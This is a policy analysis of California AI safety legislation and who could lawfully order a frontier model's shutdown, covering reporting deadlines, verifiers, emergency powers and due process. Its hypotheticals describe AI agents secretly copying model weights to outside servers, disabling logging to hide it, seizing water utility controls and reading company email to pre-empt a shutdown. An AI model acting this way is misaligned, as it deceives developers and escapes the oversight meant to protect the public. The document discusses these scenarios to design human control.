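Large frontier developers may redact the safety frameworks and transparency reports they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, but the act does not require them to give it to the state. The redacted passages may be the ones an official most needs, such as a description of how testers got past a model's safeguards.

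If companies had to send the government unredacted reports, officials could learn a model's weaknesses before an emergency, but secrets in the reports may leak. SB 53 already exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from California's public records law, and a bill could extend that exemption to the unredacted reports. The exemption would not stop hackers from attacking the state's computers, so the most dangerous details might be safer if officials read them at the company.

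Large developers must also send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They could show that a company is becoming more worried about a model, but they are too infrequent to reveal an attack in progress.

The state may learn of a danger from employees if their company does not report it. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee does not need proof, only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. If an employee sues and shows that reporting the danger contributed to being fired, the company must show by clear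 and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway.

However, the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the servers and notices agents copying files to an outside machine may not qualify. Older whistleblower law protects other employees who report legal violations, but a model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no law. GovOps recommends wider protection. It would be useful to cover anyone who works on the company's systems, including contractors, and to add Cal OES to the authorities they can safely contact. At present, a covered employee's warning goes to the Attorney General, who may pass it on but does not have to.

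### From the first alarm to a decision

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday, a company's monitoring software raises an alarm about agents in an internal test. The agents are copying the model's weights to a rented server outside the company and have switched off some logging to hide it. By 3 p.m. the engineers have confirmed this, but they do not know whether the copy is complete.

Under current law, the agents' secret copying of the weights is probably a critical safety incident because the model deceived its developer. The company has 15 days to tell Cal OES. If the agents had copied the weights openly, the company would not have had to report it, and Cal OES might first have read about it in a quarterly summary. Under the GovOps proposal, the company would have until 3 p.m. on Wednesday to report the incident, or 3 p.m. on Tuesday if a catastrophe were imminent.

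Cal OES would then have to question the company, check the logs and brief whoever can order a shutdown. SB 53 sets no deadline for any of this. Assuming that it takes 12 hours, the times add up as follows:

| Step | Current law | GovOps proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Company confirms the alarm (assumed) | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Company reports to Cal OES | up to 360 hours | up to 48 hours, or 24 if catastrophe is imminent |
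| Cal OES checks the report and briefs the decision-maker (assumed) | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Total | up to 378 hours | up to 66 hours, or 42 |

The proposal would cut the wait from almost 16 days to less than three, but even 42 hours could be far too long if the copied model is already running elsewhere. A company that wants help can telephone the state within minutes, so the deadlines matter most for a company that would rather not be shut down and might use every hour it has. Such a company might also argue that it "discovered" the incident only when its lawyers concluded that the event met the legal definition. A bill could prevent this by counting the time from when staff first have good reason to suspect an incident.

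An on-site verifier with a duty to call the state could save more time than a shorter deadline. If the verifier called at 3 p.m. on Monday, the decision-maker would have the evidence by 3 a.m. on Tuesday, 18 hours after the alarm. This works only if the verifier is willing to call and someone at the state can judge what the verifier says.

### Verifiers and their clients

SB 813 lets an IVO charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates. The payment cannot depend on the result, and GovOps must consider whether the IVO is free of the company's control. These rules address bribery better than the wish to be hired again. An IVO that specializes in frontier models may have only five to eight potential clients, based on Brookings' estimate of how many companies SB 53 covers. Losing one could cost it a large part of its income, and an IVO whose warning led to a shutdown might expect to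 lose several.

People may also hope to work for the companies they check, which often pay better. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version restricts auditors only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply for a job at the company once it ends.

Anthropic, which would itself be under review, has suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. GovOps recommends a surcharge on auditing fees, but that money would fund public computing, and companies would still pay the verifiers. A simple alternative would be for companies to pay the state, which would assign an IVO to each company. Companies could then no longer pick a lenient verifier or drop a strict one.

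There may also be too few verifiers. The Assembly committee quotes a letter opposing AB 1405 in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent." These groups had an interest in saying so, but their complaint that auditors lacked common standards and resources was reasonable. Mandatory testing would create demand for auditors, but training good ones would take time.

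### The state's own expertise

The state would need its own experts even if every verifier were honest. If a verifier says a model is dangerous and the company says the test was flawed, an official who cannot follow the argument has little basis for deciding who is right. A state that relied on verifiers to make up for a shortage of its own experts would also struggle to notice when a verifier was wrong.

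Critics raised this problem while SB 813 was still a bill. An earlier version would have created a seven-member commission to set AI safety standards, and the Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the necessary range of expertise. The final law gives the work to GovOps, with help from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups can help write good criteria for IVOs, but they are not a team that can examine logs at any hour.

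California has started to build some of the relevant skills. In August the Governor of California (2026) told agencies to set up an AI Cyber Defense Program in the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center and to name an AI cybersecurity officer in every state agency. The program's work includes responding to incidents, so its staff could be well placed to judge whether agents had copied a model's weights.

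Money is another constraint. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports that GovOps expected enrolling auditors and handling complaints about them to cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the auditor program. A team able to assess a frontier model at short notice would cost extra, and the state would have to compete with AI companies to staff it.

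On 1 December Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start their administrative work before any bill passes (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the Legislature on independent verification and "full incident reporting".

Cybersecurity staff would be much less help in judging whether a chatbot coaches people in growing viruses. That takes a biologist, and the state has some in its public health laboratories. SB 53 already allows Cal OES to send critical safety incident reports to "appropriate state agencies". Cal OES could agree in advance with those laboratories on who will take its calls and who may read a company's confidential test results.

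## Who would give the order, and what law that takes

However good the evidence is, nobody can order a model's shutdown until the law says who may sign the order. The Governor of California's release gives the authority to "the state" and names no official or agency. A bill would have to specify whether that means the governor, an emergency manager or a committee, since each would probably handle an urgent decision in the middle of the night very differently.

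### The possible decision-makers

Four existing officials could plausibly do the job, or the Legislature could create a new body.

| Candidate | Who chooses them | Current part in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | Voters | Can proclaim a state of emergency |
| Director of Cal OES | Governor, with Senate confirmation | Receives critical safety incident reports |
| Secretary of GovOps | Governor, with Senate confirmation | Will approve IVOs and register auditors |
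| Attorney General | Voters | Sues companies that break SB 53 |
| New commission | Depends on the statute | None |

The governor has the strongest claim to a decision this expensive, because voters can punish a bad one. The governor can also act at once and direct every agency that would have to help. But the governor would depend on others for the technical judgment, and has reasons to hesitate that are unrelated to the danger. The AI company may have donated to the governor's campaign, and the state budget may depend on the taxes its employees pay. A shutdown would also be national news, which might tempt an ambitious governor to order one too soon.

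The director of Cal OES would be less exposed to those temptations and more used to deciding quickly with incomplete information. The office already receives incident reports, so it would not have to get them from another agency. It also oversees the State Threat Assessment System and the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to a California Senate budget document. Newsom told agencies to put the new AI Cyber Defense Program in the Cybersecurity Integration Center. Government Code section 11549.65 also requires Cal OES to analyze, as appropriate, the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. That work is relevant preparation, although studying threats in general is different from judging one model in an afternoon.

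Cal OES mostly coordinates other agencies' responses to fires, floods and earthquakes, though, and those agencies usually want its help, while an AI company that thinks its model is safe would not. The director also serves at the governor's pleasure, so a director who ordered a shutdown against the governor's wishes could be fired the next day.

GovOps knows the policy best, since it wrote the recommendations. But it will also approve the IVOs, which creates a conflict of interest. If an approved IVO had missed a danger that somebody else found, a shutdown order would expose GovOps's mistake. If an IVO reported a danger and the company disputed its tests, GovOps would be judging the work of a body it had approved. GovOps mainly runs the state's internal administration, so it would also have to build an emergency operation, which Cal OES already has.

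The Attorney General is independent of the governor and has lawyers who know these companies well. But the office is already suing OpenAI. If Attorney General Bonta could also order shutdowns, OpenAI's lawyers would have to wonder during settlement talks whether refusing to settle would make an order more likely. The office would also normally defend a shutdown order in court, and it would find it hard to give frank advice about dropping its own order.

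A new commission could have experts as members and protect them from dismissal. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, filed as ballot initiative 25-0034, proposed a California AI Safety Commission. The initiative's criteria for which companies to regulate included annual spending of more than $500 million on AI research and training systems with more than 10^26 operations. The commission could have adjusted the computing threshold by regulation, which would have let it keep up with more efficient training. The initiative has not become law, so the commission does not exist.

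Commissions are also slow. California's open-meeting law normally requires state bodies to give ten days' notice of a meeting. The law has exceptions for emergencies, but members still have to be reached, briefed and persuaded. A statute could let the chair issue a temporary order for the others to vote on later. In practice this would give the emergency power to one person, so it would matter less whether that person chaired a commission or ran an agency.

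The most promising arrangement would probably let the Cal OES director issue a two-day order that only the governor could extend. An official with access to the evidence would act first, and an elected one would soon have to take responsibility for the result. The Attorney General could go to court if the company disobeyed. California did something similar in March 2020, when the State Public Health Officer ordered residents to stay at home because of Covid-19 and Governor Newsom issued an executive order the same day telling them to comply.

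Under this arrangement, a governor determined to protect a company could still let the order lapse after two days, but would have to do so publicly, with the director's evidence on file. The statute would also need to name deputies for both officials, because a model could escape while one of them is unreachable.

### What the governor can already do

Some supporters think California does not need to wait for a new law. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside auditing of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session of the Legislature or use his existing authorities (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026). The broadest of those authorities comes from the California Emergency Services Act of 1970.

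Under that act, the governor must first proclaim a state of emergency. The governor can do so only when a disaster, or extreme peril to people and property in the state, is likely to be more than any single city or county can control. The act lists causes such as fire, epidemic and cyberterrorism, but also allows for "other conditions". The governor must also find that local authorities cannot cope, unless they have asked for the proclamation.

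The governor may then use all of the state's police power, which is its general power to protect health and safety, in the affected area. The governor's written orders have the force of law and take effect immediately. The governor can also commandeer private property if the state pays its reasonable value.

These powers can apply to private companies. During the Covid-19 emergency, state orders closed businesses across California, most of which had done nothing wrong. In *Newsom v. Superior Court* (2021), a state appeals court held that the act lets a governor make new rules by emergency order, as well as suspend existing ones.

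Suppose AI agents have taken over the controls of water utilities in six counties. The governor would have a strong case for proclaiming an emergency and ordering the developer to halt the agents. In the state's legal definition of an emergency, "cyberterrorism" suggests human terrorists, but "other conditions" should cover agents that nobody directed. And no single county could stop the model.

The chatbot that coaches people in growing a virus is a harder case. Peril is enough under the act, so the governor would not have to wait for an outbreak. But the peril has to exist now, and the governor would be relying on a conversation that someone might have with a chatbot. A judge could accept this, given how many people might die, or could conclude that the Legislature was thinking of floods and riots and that such an unusual use of the act needs clearer wording.

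Even if a court agreed that there was an emergency, the penalty for disobeying would be weak. Violating an order under the act is a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in jail, or both. The fine would be trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, although its executives might worry about jail. The state could ask a judge to compel the company to obey, but that takes time.

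The power to commandeer property seems more forceful because, in principle, the governor could use it to take over a data center in California and switch off the servers. But the company might also be running the model in another state, and California would owe the company the reasonable value of the servers, which are very expensive. Officials would also need to know which servers to switch off, and the company's employees would be best able to tell them.

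The Emergency Services Act was not written with dangerous AI models in mind, and it does not require a company to keep a working off switch or to show beforehand that the switch works. A governor might also wait too long to use the Act, because proclaiming an emergency tells the whole state that it is in extreme peril. A shutdown statute could let an official act against one company on narrower grounds and with less public alarm, and it could set a penalty large enough to deter the company from disobeying.

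### The route to a new law

Newsom's planned executive order cannot create the power to order a shutdown, because outside an emergency a governor can use executive orders to direct state agencies but not to impose new legal duties on private companies. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), which reprints a CalMatters article, Newsom wants agencies to "hit the ground running" on laws that he believes could pass within months. The order could still save time if, for example, Cal OES used it to draft a form for shutdown orders or start recruiting people who can read a company's logs.

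Newsom would prefer that the Legislature pass the bills in a special session, which a governor can call on subjects of his choosing. But the new Legislature only assembled on 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office on 4 January 2027, so the decision will more likely fall to Becerra. He has called the GovOps report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

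The CalMatters article adds that a special session would let the legislation take effect immediately. Under the state constitution, that is true only of an urgency bill, which lawmakers can pass in either kind of session. The choices are:

- **An urgency bill** takes effect as soon as it becomes law, but it needs two-thirds of each house, which is 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members.
- **An ordinary bill in a special session** needs only a majority, 21 senators and 41 Assembly members, and takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends.
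- **An ordinary bill in the 2027 regular session** also needs a majority, but would normally take effect on 1 January 2028.

If a special session ended on 1 March 2027, an ordinary bill from it would take effect on 31 May, seven months before one from the regular session. A special session is also exempt from the constitutional rule that lawmakers can't act on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction unless three-quarters of the house agree to waive the wait. For bills introduced on 7 December, the wait ends on 7 January.

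The state constitution does not let an urgency statute create an office or change the duties of one, which seems to rule out a new commission. A company might also argue that ordering AI shutdowns would change the duties of the Cal OES director. Courts might answer that responding to emergencies has always been the director's job, but a law meant for use within hours should not take effect before that question is settled. An ordinary bill passed in a special session looks safer, if the state can tolerate a delay of about three months.

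### The bills of 7 December

Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the GovOps recommendations, but he did not name them. When the new session opened, State Senators Josh Becker and Jerry McNerney both introduced AI safety bills.

Becker's bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would give Cal OES considerable power over frontier developers, but mainly to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they use their computing power, and independent evaluators would check them. The bill would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving companies could devote to self-improvement, and Cal OES would adjust the caps every quarter, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

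It is less clear whether Cal OES could stop a model that people already use. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that the office could "limit the deployment" of frontier models, which might amount to a shutdown if the limit can be zero. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes a narrower power to delay the *internal* deployment of *new* models. Under that version, the office could tell a company to keep its next model from its own engineers while a dangerous chatbot stayed available to the public.

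Cal OES's trigger also differs from GovOps's. Cal OES could step in when AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' ability to control their systems, and it might first look for alternatives with the companies. A single model that breaks out of a test might not meet that condition if its developer is making slow progress. Caps that officials review quarterly are also poorly suited to an emergency that lasts a few hours.

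One of McNerney's bills would temporarily pause work on recursive self-improvement. Another would require the outside evaluators established by his earlier law, SB 813, to oversee AI development continuously. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package, apparently the same one, that would also create safety standards and "ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI". A shutdown plan resembles GovOps's risk containment protocol and would not by itself force an unwilling company to shut down its model.

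None of these accounts describes an official who could order the immediate shutdown of a running model. So the most publicized part of the GovOps proposal may be the one that still lacks a bill. Lawmakers could add this power by amending Becker's bill, which already gives Cal OES new powers over the right companies. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists Bonta as a sponsor of that bill, along with the advocacy groups Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. His sponsorship suggests that he is content for Cal OES, rather than his own office, to have powers of this kind.

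Lawmakers introduced more than a dozen AI bills that day, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). One proposal would place state evaluators inside large AI companies. If Cal OES ends up with the shutdown power, it could then call a state employee who had been watching the model for months. Another would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control. That would give companies a strong reason to prevent escapes, but it could also lead their engineers to ask for a lawyer before talking to Cal OES.

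### Supporters and opponents

Most of the supporters work on AI safety and law, and they want quick action. Bullock of LawAI, who had expected little from the kill-switch part, praised the whole report as "tightly focused on the most important things". Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, thought the report took the problem seriously and urged the state to turn its recommendations into law without delay. AVERI's support deserves slightly less weight because mandatory verification would make its specialty much more important, but its request for speed does not depend on that.

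The grassroots campaign AI Special Session disagrees with GovOps mainly about a different power, a cap on automated AI research. GovOps wants the state to have standby authority to impose a cap once this research creates a material risk of catastrophe, but advises against imposing one immediately. The campaign's *Newsom* quotes that advice and rejects it, because by the time the danger is clear it may be too late to act. The same worry applies to a shutdown order, which also requires evidence of a particular danger, whereas an immediate cap would apply before anyone had found one. If the campaigners are right about how fast AI is moving, the state would need both the cap and the shutdown power.

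Industry groups objected before GovOps published its report. Less than two weeks before the release, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, called for the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). It hoped Congress would pay more attention to consumer protection and to people's access to the benefits of technology. OpenAI made a similar argument against SB 1047 in 2024, saying that rules for frontier models affect national security and competitiveness and so belong with the federal government.

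In a July 2024 letter about SB 1047, Anthropic asked lawmakers to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to focus on holding companies responsible for harm, rather than enforcing safety rules before any harm had occurred. It later viewed the bill more favorably, and it endorsed SB 53 in 2025. But its original objection applies especially to a shutdown order, which would be enforced before harm occurred by officials who might not understand the model.

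Waiting for harm makes sense when a court can compensate the victims afterward, but much less sense for an epidemic, where many of the victims would be dead and the damages could exceed the company's assets. Anthropic's worry about a new agency is harder to dismiss, because an inexperienced regulator could do a lot of damage with this power. That is a reason to give the power to an established office and to fund technical staff before they are needed.

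Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who later helped lead the experts behind the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, objected to SB 1047's kill switch because of its effect on open-weight developers. She argued in 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared somebody could switch it off. A new statute could exempt downloaded copies from shutdown orders, as the final version of SB 1047 did, but businesses that rent a model over the internet would still have reason to worry. A hospital that depends on one would want to know how much warning it would get and whether the official ordering the shutdown had to consider its patients.

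## What review a company would get

GovOps recommends that a shutdown order bind the company immediately and stay in force while a court reviews it. The company could ask the court to suspend the order in the meantime, but the model would stay off unless a judge agreed.

A stay suspends the shutdown order while a court reviews it. A judge can grant one within days, based on an initial view of who is likely to win, whereas a final ruling on whether the order was lawful may take months. The decision on a stay is more urgent for a company that is losing sales every hour.

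A company can, by contrast, challenge a corrective-action order before it takes effect. If Cal OES tells a company to repair the logging on its agents and the company thinks the repair is pointless, it can sue and carry on as before until the court rules. That is sensible, since poor logging is unlikely to cause immediate deaths. But an official who expects a six-month court fight over a repair may be tempted to call the same problem an emergency. The Legislature could reduce that temptation by requiring courts to decide these challenges within, say, 30 days.

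Parag Amin, a lawyer who wrote to Newsweek about the proposal, compared kill switches to the fire extinguishers that businesses have to keep. That comparison fits the duty to have a switch, but a shutdown order is more like a fire marshal clearing a theater during a play. The company would want to know why the state thought its model was dangerous.

### When the state may act before a hearing

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking a person's property "without due process of law". Companies count as persons here, and their model weights and customer contracts are property. A state must normally tell the owner what it plans to do and hold some kind of hearing before it acts, but the Supreme Court has allowed exceptions in emergencies for more than a century.

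In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry they believed were rotten. The Court held that the city could destroy the poultry without a hearing first, because bad food endangers anyone who eats it. The owner could sue afterwards and recover damages if the poultry had been good.

*Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) extended the exception to a product that nobody called dangerous. Federal officials seized shipments of a vitamin supplement because they thought a booklet sold with it misled buyers. They had to find probable cause first, but the Supreme Court held that the seller had no right to contest that finding until the case reached court.

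The closest precedent is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). A federal law required inspectors to halt a strip mine immediately if a violation endangered the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. The operator could ask for temporary relief, the government had five days to answer, and the operator could then go to court. A lower court had found this process too slow, but the Supreme Court upheld it. Mine operators had pointed to orders that inspectors issued by mistake. The justices replied that some mistakes are inevitable in any regulatory program and that the Constitution requires only a fair procedure.

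A court would therefore probably let California shut a model down before a hearing. That is less certain, though, because none of these cases involved a product that millions of people use at work. In *Hodel*, the justices also relied on the law's fairly specific conditions, which limited what inspectors could do. "Credible reason" and "major loss-of-control event" are less specific, so a bill that left them undefined would be easier to challenge.

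Customers would have weaker rights than the company. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government withdrew a nursing home's funding, which meant many residents would have to move. The Court held that the residents had no right to a hearing, because the government had acted against the home and affected them only indirectly. A hospital that relied on a halted model would be in much the same position, unless the statute gave it a right to be heard.

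### How soon the hearing must come

If the state acts before holding a hearing, it owes the company a prompt one afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. The Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension because the test was good evidence. But it found a due process violation because the law set no date for a hearing and gave officials up to 30 days after the hearing to decide, so the trainer could have served his whole suspension before anyone ruled on it.

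The Court allowed a much longer wait in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988). Federal regulators had suspended a bank president after a grand jury charged him with making false statements. He could get a hearing within 30 days of asking and a decision within another 60. The justices accepted up to 90 days partly because the grand jury had already examined the evidence independently, which made a mistake less likely.

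An IVO's independent finding could serve the same purpose as the grand jury's. If an IVO had tested a chatbot and seen it coach someone through growing a virus, a court might tolerate a somewhat longer wait for review than if one official had acted on an engineer's email.

*Barchi* also raises a problem for very short orders. A two-day order could expire before a judge had read the court filings, and the state could then issue another. A statute should let the company challenge an order that has already expired, so that officials cannot avoid review by keeping every order brief.

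### The cost of ten days offline

Courts usually decide how much procedure the Constitution requires by using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man who lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. They weigh:

- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would help;
- the government's interest, including what the extra safeguard would cost.

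Suppose California halted all of Anthropic's models for ten days. The company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That is about $185 million a day, or $1.85 billion over the ten days.

This figure is an upper bound on the sales lost during the halt, because the order might cover only one model and some customers would have paid in advance. But it leaves out later sales lost from customers who switch to a rival and never return. The company would also save little while offline, because it would still have to pay for most of its computers and staff.

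The company's loss is enormous, but courts tend to worry more about people who may be unable to pay their rent. Eldridge lost his case even though he depended on his benefits far more than a large company depends on ten days of sales.

The risk of a mistake is high, since even a justified order will often turn out to have been unnecessary. A hearing can catch plain errors, such as a misread log or an agent that the company had already stopped, but it can't determine whether an uncertain danger will come to pass.

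Holding the hearing first would let the company keep a day's revenue for each day the hearing took, but the public would face the danger for that day. Assuming again that a shutdown would certainly prevent the disaster, the break-even chance for each day of waiting is $185 million divided by the cost of the disaster:

| Cost of the disaster | Daily chance above which shutting down first is cheaper |
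|---|---|
| $1 billion | 18.5 percent |
| $10 billion | 1.85 percent |
| $100 billion | 0.185 percent |

The state has a strong case for acting first to prevent an epidemic, but a weak one for halting everything Anthropic sells to prevent $1 billion of property damage, unless that damage is imminent. A narrower order would cost less and be easier to justify.

A fast hearing *after* the shutdown is a much better trade-off. The model would already be off, so the public would face no added danger during the hearing. If the order was a mistake, lifting it after one day instead of ten would save the company up to $1.67 billion. The state would mainly have to commit the time of a few lawyers and engineers.

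Judges would probably reach a similar result, though they don't do this arithmetic and would not put a dollar value on 50 deaths. The company would probably have no right to a hearing before the shutdown but a strong right to one within days.

### California's rules for emergency decisions

California already has a general procedure for urgent agency decisions, in the part of the Government Code that begins at section 11460.10. An agency can use it only when an immediate danger to public health, safety or welfare requires immediate action. The agency may do only what is necessary to avoid the danger, and only temporarily. If practicable, it must first give the company notice and a chance to respond, which can be done by telephone. It must also briefly explain its reasons.

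After that, the agency has ten days to begin a fuller proceeding. The company can go to court without waiting for it, and a judge must hold a hearing within 15 days after the agency receives the company's petition. The judge decides whether substantial evidence supports the agency's findings. The only relief available at this stage is a stay.

Much of this would suit a shutdown order. A ten-minute call could reveal that officials had named the wrong model. But a fifteen-day wait is too long, because it could cost a company like Anthropic about $2.8 billion.

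The procedure also might not apply. It governs how agencies use powers they already have, and no agency has the power to order these shutdowns. Before using the procedure, an agency must adopt a regulation describing the emergencies it will use it for. The rules also exempt the governor's office, which by statute includes Cal OES. If the Legislature gave Cal OES the shutdown power without specifying a procedure, a company might get none of these protections.

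On 24 October 2023, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) immediately suspended the driverless car permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

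The DMV said that Cruise had at first shown it only the part of the crash video before the dragging, while Cruise said it had shown the whole video. In 2024 Cruise admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had filed a false report about the crash with a different agency. So the DMV had good reason to doubt Cruise's candor, but it had needed the company's recording to find out what happened. California would often need evidence from an AI company whose candor it had similar reason to doubt.

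The suspension took effect immediately, but the DMV took 22 days to decide to impose it. By its own account, the DMV had received the full video on 13 October, 11 days before the suspension. An official could not spend that long reviewing evidence while AI agents were copying themselves to outside servers.

Cruise also needed the state's permission to run driverless cars, so the DMV could withdraw that permission and set conditions for restoring it. Frontier developers need no such permit. The DMV still let Cruise test cars with a human safety driver, which is a good precedent for using a lower level of a risk containment protocol. Two days later, Cruise voluntarily paused its driverless cars across the country.

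### Whether a shutdown would restrict speech

A company could also argue that a shutdown violates the First Amendment by silencing the company or by cutting users off from information. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to say that they did.

The state's best precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app, which had about 170 million American users, or see it shut down in the United States. The Supreme Court assumed that the law burdened speech but upheld it because the government wanted to keep Americans' data from China, a purpose unrelated to the content of the videos. For a law with such a purpose, the government must show that it serves an important interest and does not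 burden substantially more speech than necessary.

An order to halt agents that were breaking into water utilities should pass that test. The chatbot that coaches people in growing a virus is a harder case. The danger comes from what it writes, so a court might demand the narrowest restriction that would work. If the company could reliably block questions about viruses, an order that also stopped the chatbot from helping with tax returns would look too broad. The state could still win, because in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even when the advice consisted only of speech.

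TikTok also had 270 days' notice, and the Supreme Court ruled before the ban took effect. Officials who restrict speech because of its content usually have to justify the restriction quickly. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court struck down a film-licensing system that left the exhibitor to start the court case. It required the censor to go to court promptly and prove that the film was not protected by the First Amendment.

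Under GovOps's sequence, it is up to the company to ask for a stay. If a judge saw a shutdown as a restriction on content, the judge could strike down the procedure for that reason alone. A simple fix would be for the statute to require the state to file its evidence in court within a day of issuing the order, and to carry the burden of proof.

xAI has already gone to court to challenge a California law that makes AI developers disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to suspend the law, and California then asked the federal appeals court to uphold that decision, arguing that the law advanced "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. But publishing information about training data is a much lighter burden than switching off a product, so a win for California in that case would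 be weak evidence that a shutdown order would survive a court challenge.

### Who would pay for a mistaken order

The Fifth Amendment requires the government, including states, to pay for private property it takes for public use. Courts rarely apply this rule to emergency safety measures. In *National Amusements v. Palmyra* (2013), a New Jersey borough had closed an open-air market for five months because of unexploded artillery shells in the ground. A federal appeals court held that the borough owed the owner nothing. California's Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Customer Co. v. Sacramento* (1995), after police wrecked a store with tear gas while trying to catch a suspect.

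A negligence suit would probably fail too, because California law generally protects officials from damages for decisions the law leaves to their judgment, even bad ones. The company would then bear the loss, whereas the owner of the poultry in 1908 could hope to recover its value if the meat was good.

The Legislature could still decide to compensate the company. If the state had to cover every loss, an official facing a possible bill of $1.85 billion might wait too long to act, but if it never paid, officials would have less reason to be careful. The best compromise is probably to compensate the company, up to a limit, only when a court finds that officials lacked a credible reason at the time they acted. The state would not pay for an order that looked right on the evidence but turned out to be needless, because it would then be paying for most of its reasonable decisions.

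### Asking a judge first

Most people who want to stop a company from doing something have to persuade a judge first. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They list five practices they call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. Much of their evidence consists of statements by the companies' own executives about the danger. No court had ruled on the claims when the article appeared, the day after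 the suit was filed.

The companies can keep working until a judge tells them to stop. To get an order before trial, the nonprofits would have to show that they are likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than stopping. The Unfair Competition Law also requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. California courts normally make private plaintiffs, but not the state, post a bond to cover the other side's losses in case the order proves wrong. A bond covering even one day of Anthropic's revenue would be far more than most charities could afford.

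Court cases can also move slowly. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Bot Mutiny reports that the request was still pending in mid-November.

Judges can act quickly. In California, someone who wants a temporary restraining order usually has to notify the other side only by 10 a.m. on the court day before the hearing, and can give less notice in exceptional circumstances. The state also has judges on call around the clock to approve emergency protective orders by telephone when a police officer believes somebody is in immediate danger of domestic violence. Critics of allowing a shutdown before review can reasonably ask why an official who wants to halt a model could not call a judge first too.

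A judge who has just read an official's warning about mass deaths may be afraid to let the company turn the model back on, so the review could be weaker in practice than on paper.

Officials might also use the power to punish a company. In 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company reportedly refused to change the safety settings on models it supplied under contract. The law blog Alston Privacy reports that a federal district court suspended the designation, but only after the government had acted.

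A shutdown order can become useless if it has to wait for a hearing, because agents that are copying a model's weights may finish first. Even with a verifier on site, the state might not have its evidence ready until 18 hours after the first alarm, and a contested hearing could easily add another day. Advance notice is also risky if the agents can read the company's email, because they might learn of the shutdown and act before it happens.

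That reply is reason enough not to require a full hearing first, but it doesn't rule out a telephone call to a duty judge, which might take half an hour. This would be a modest safeguard, since the judge would hear only the state's side and would probably approve most requests. The official would still have to explain the danger to someone outside the agency. A statute could require the call whenever a judge can be reached within an hour, and let the official act alone otherwise.

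### What a statute would have to fix

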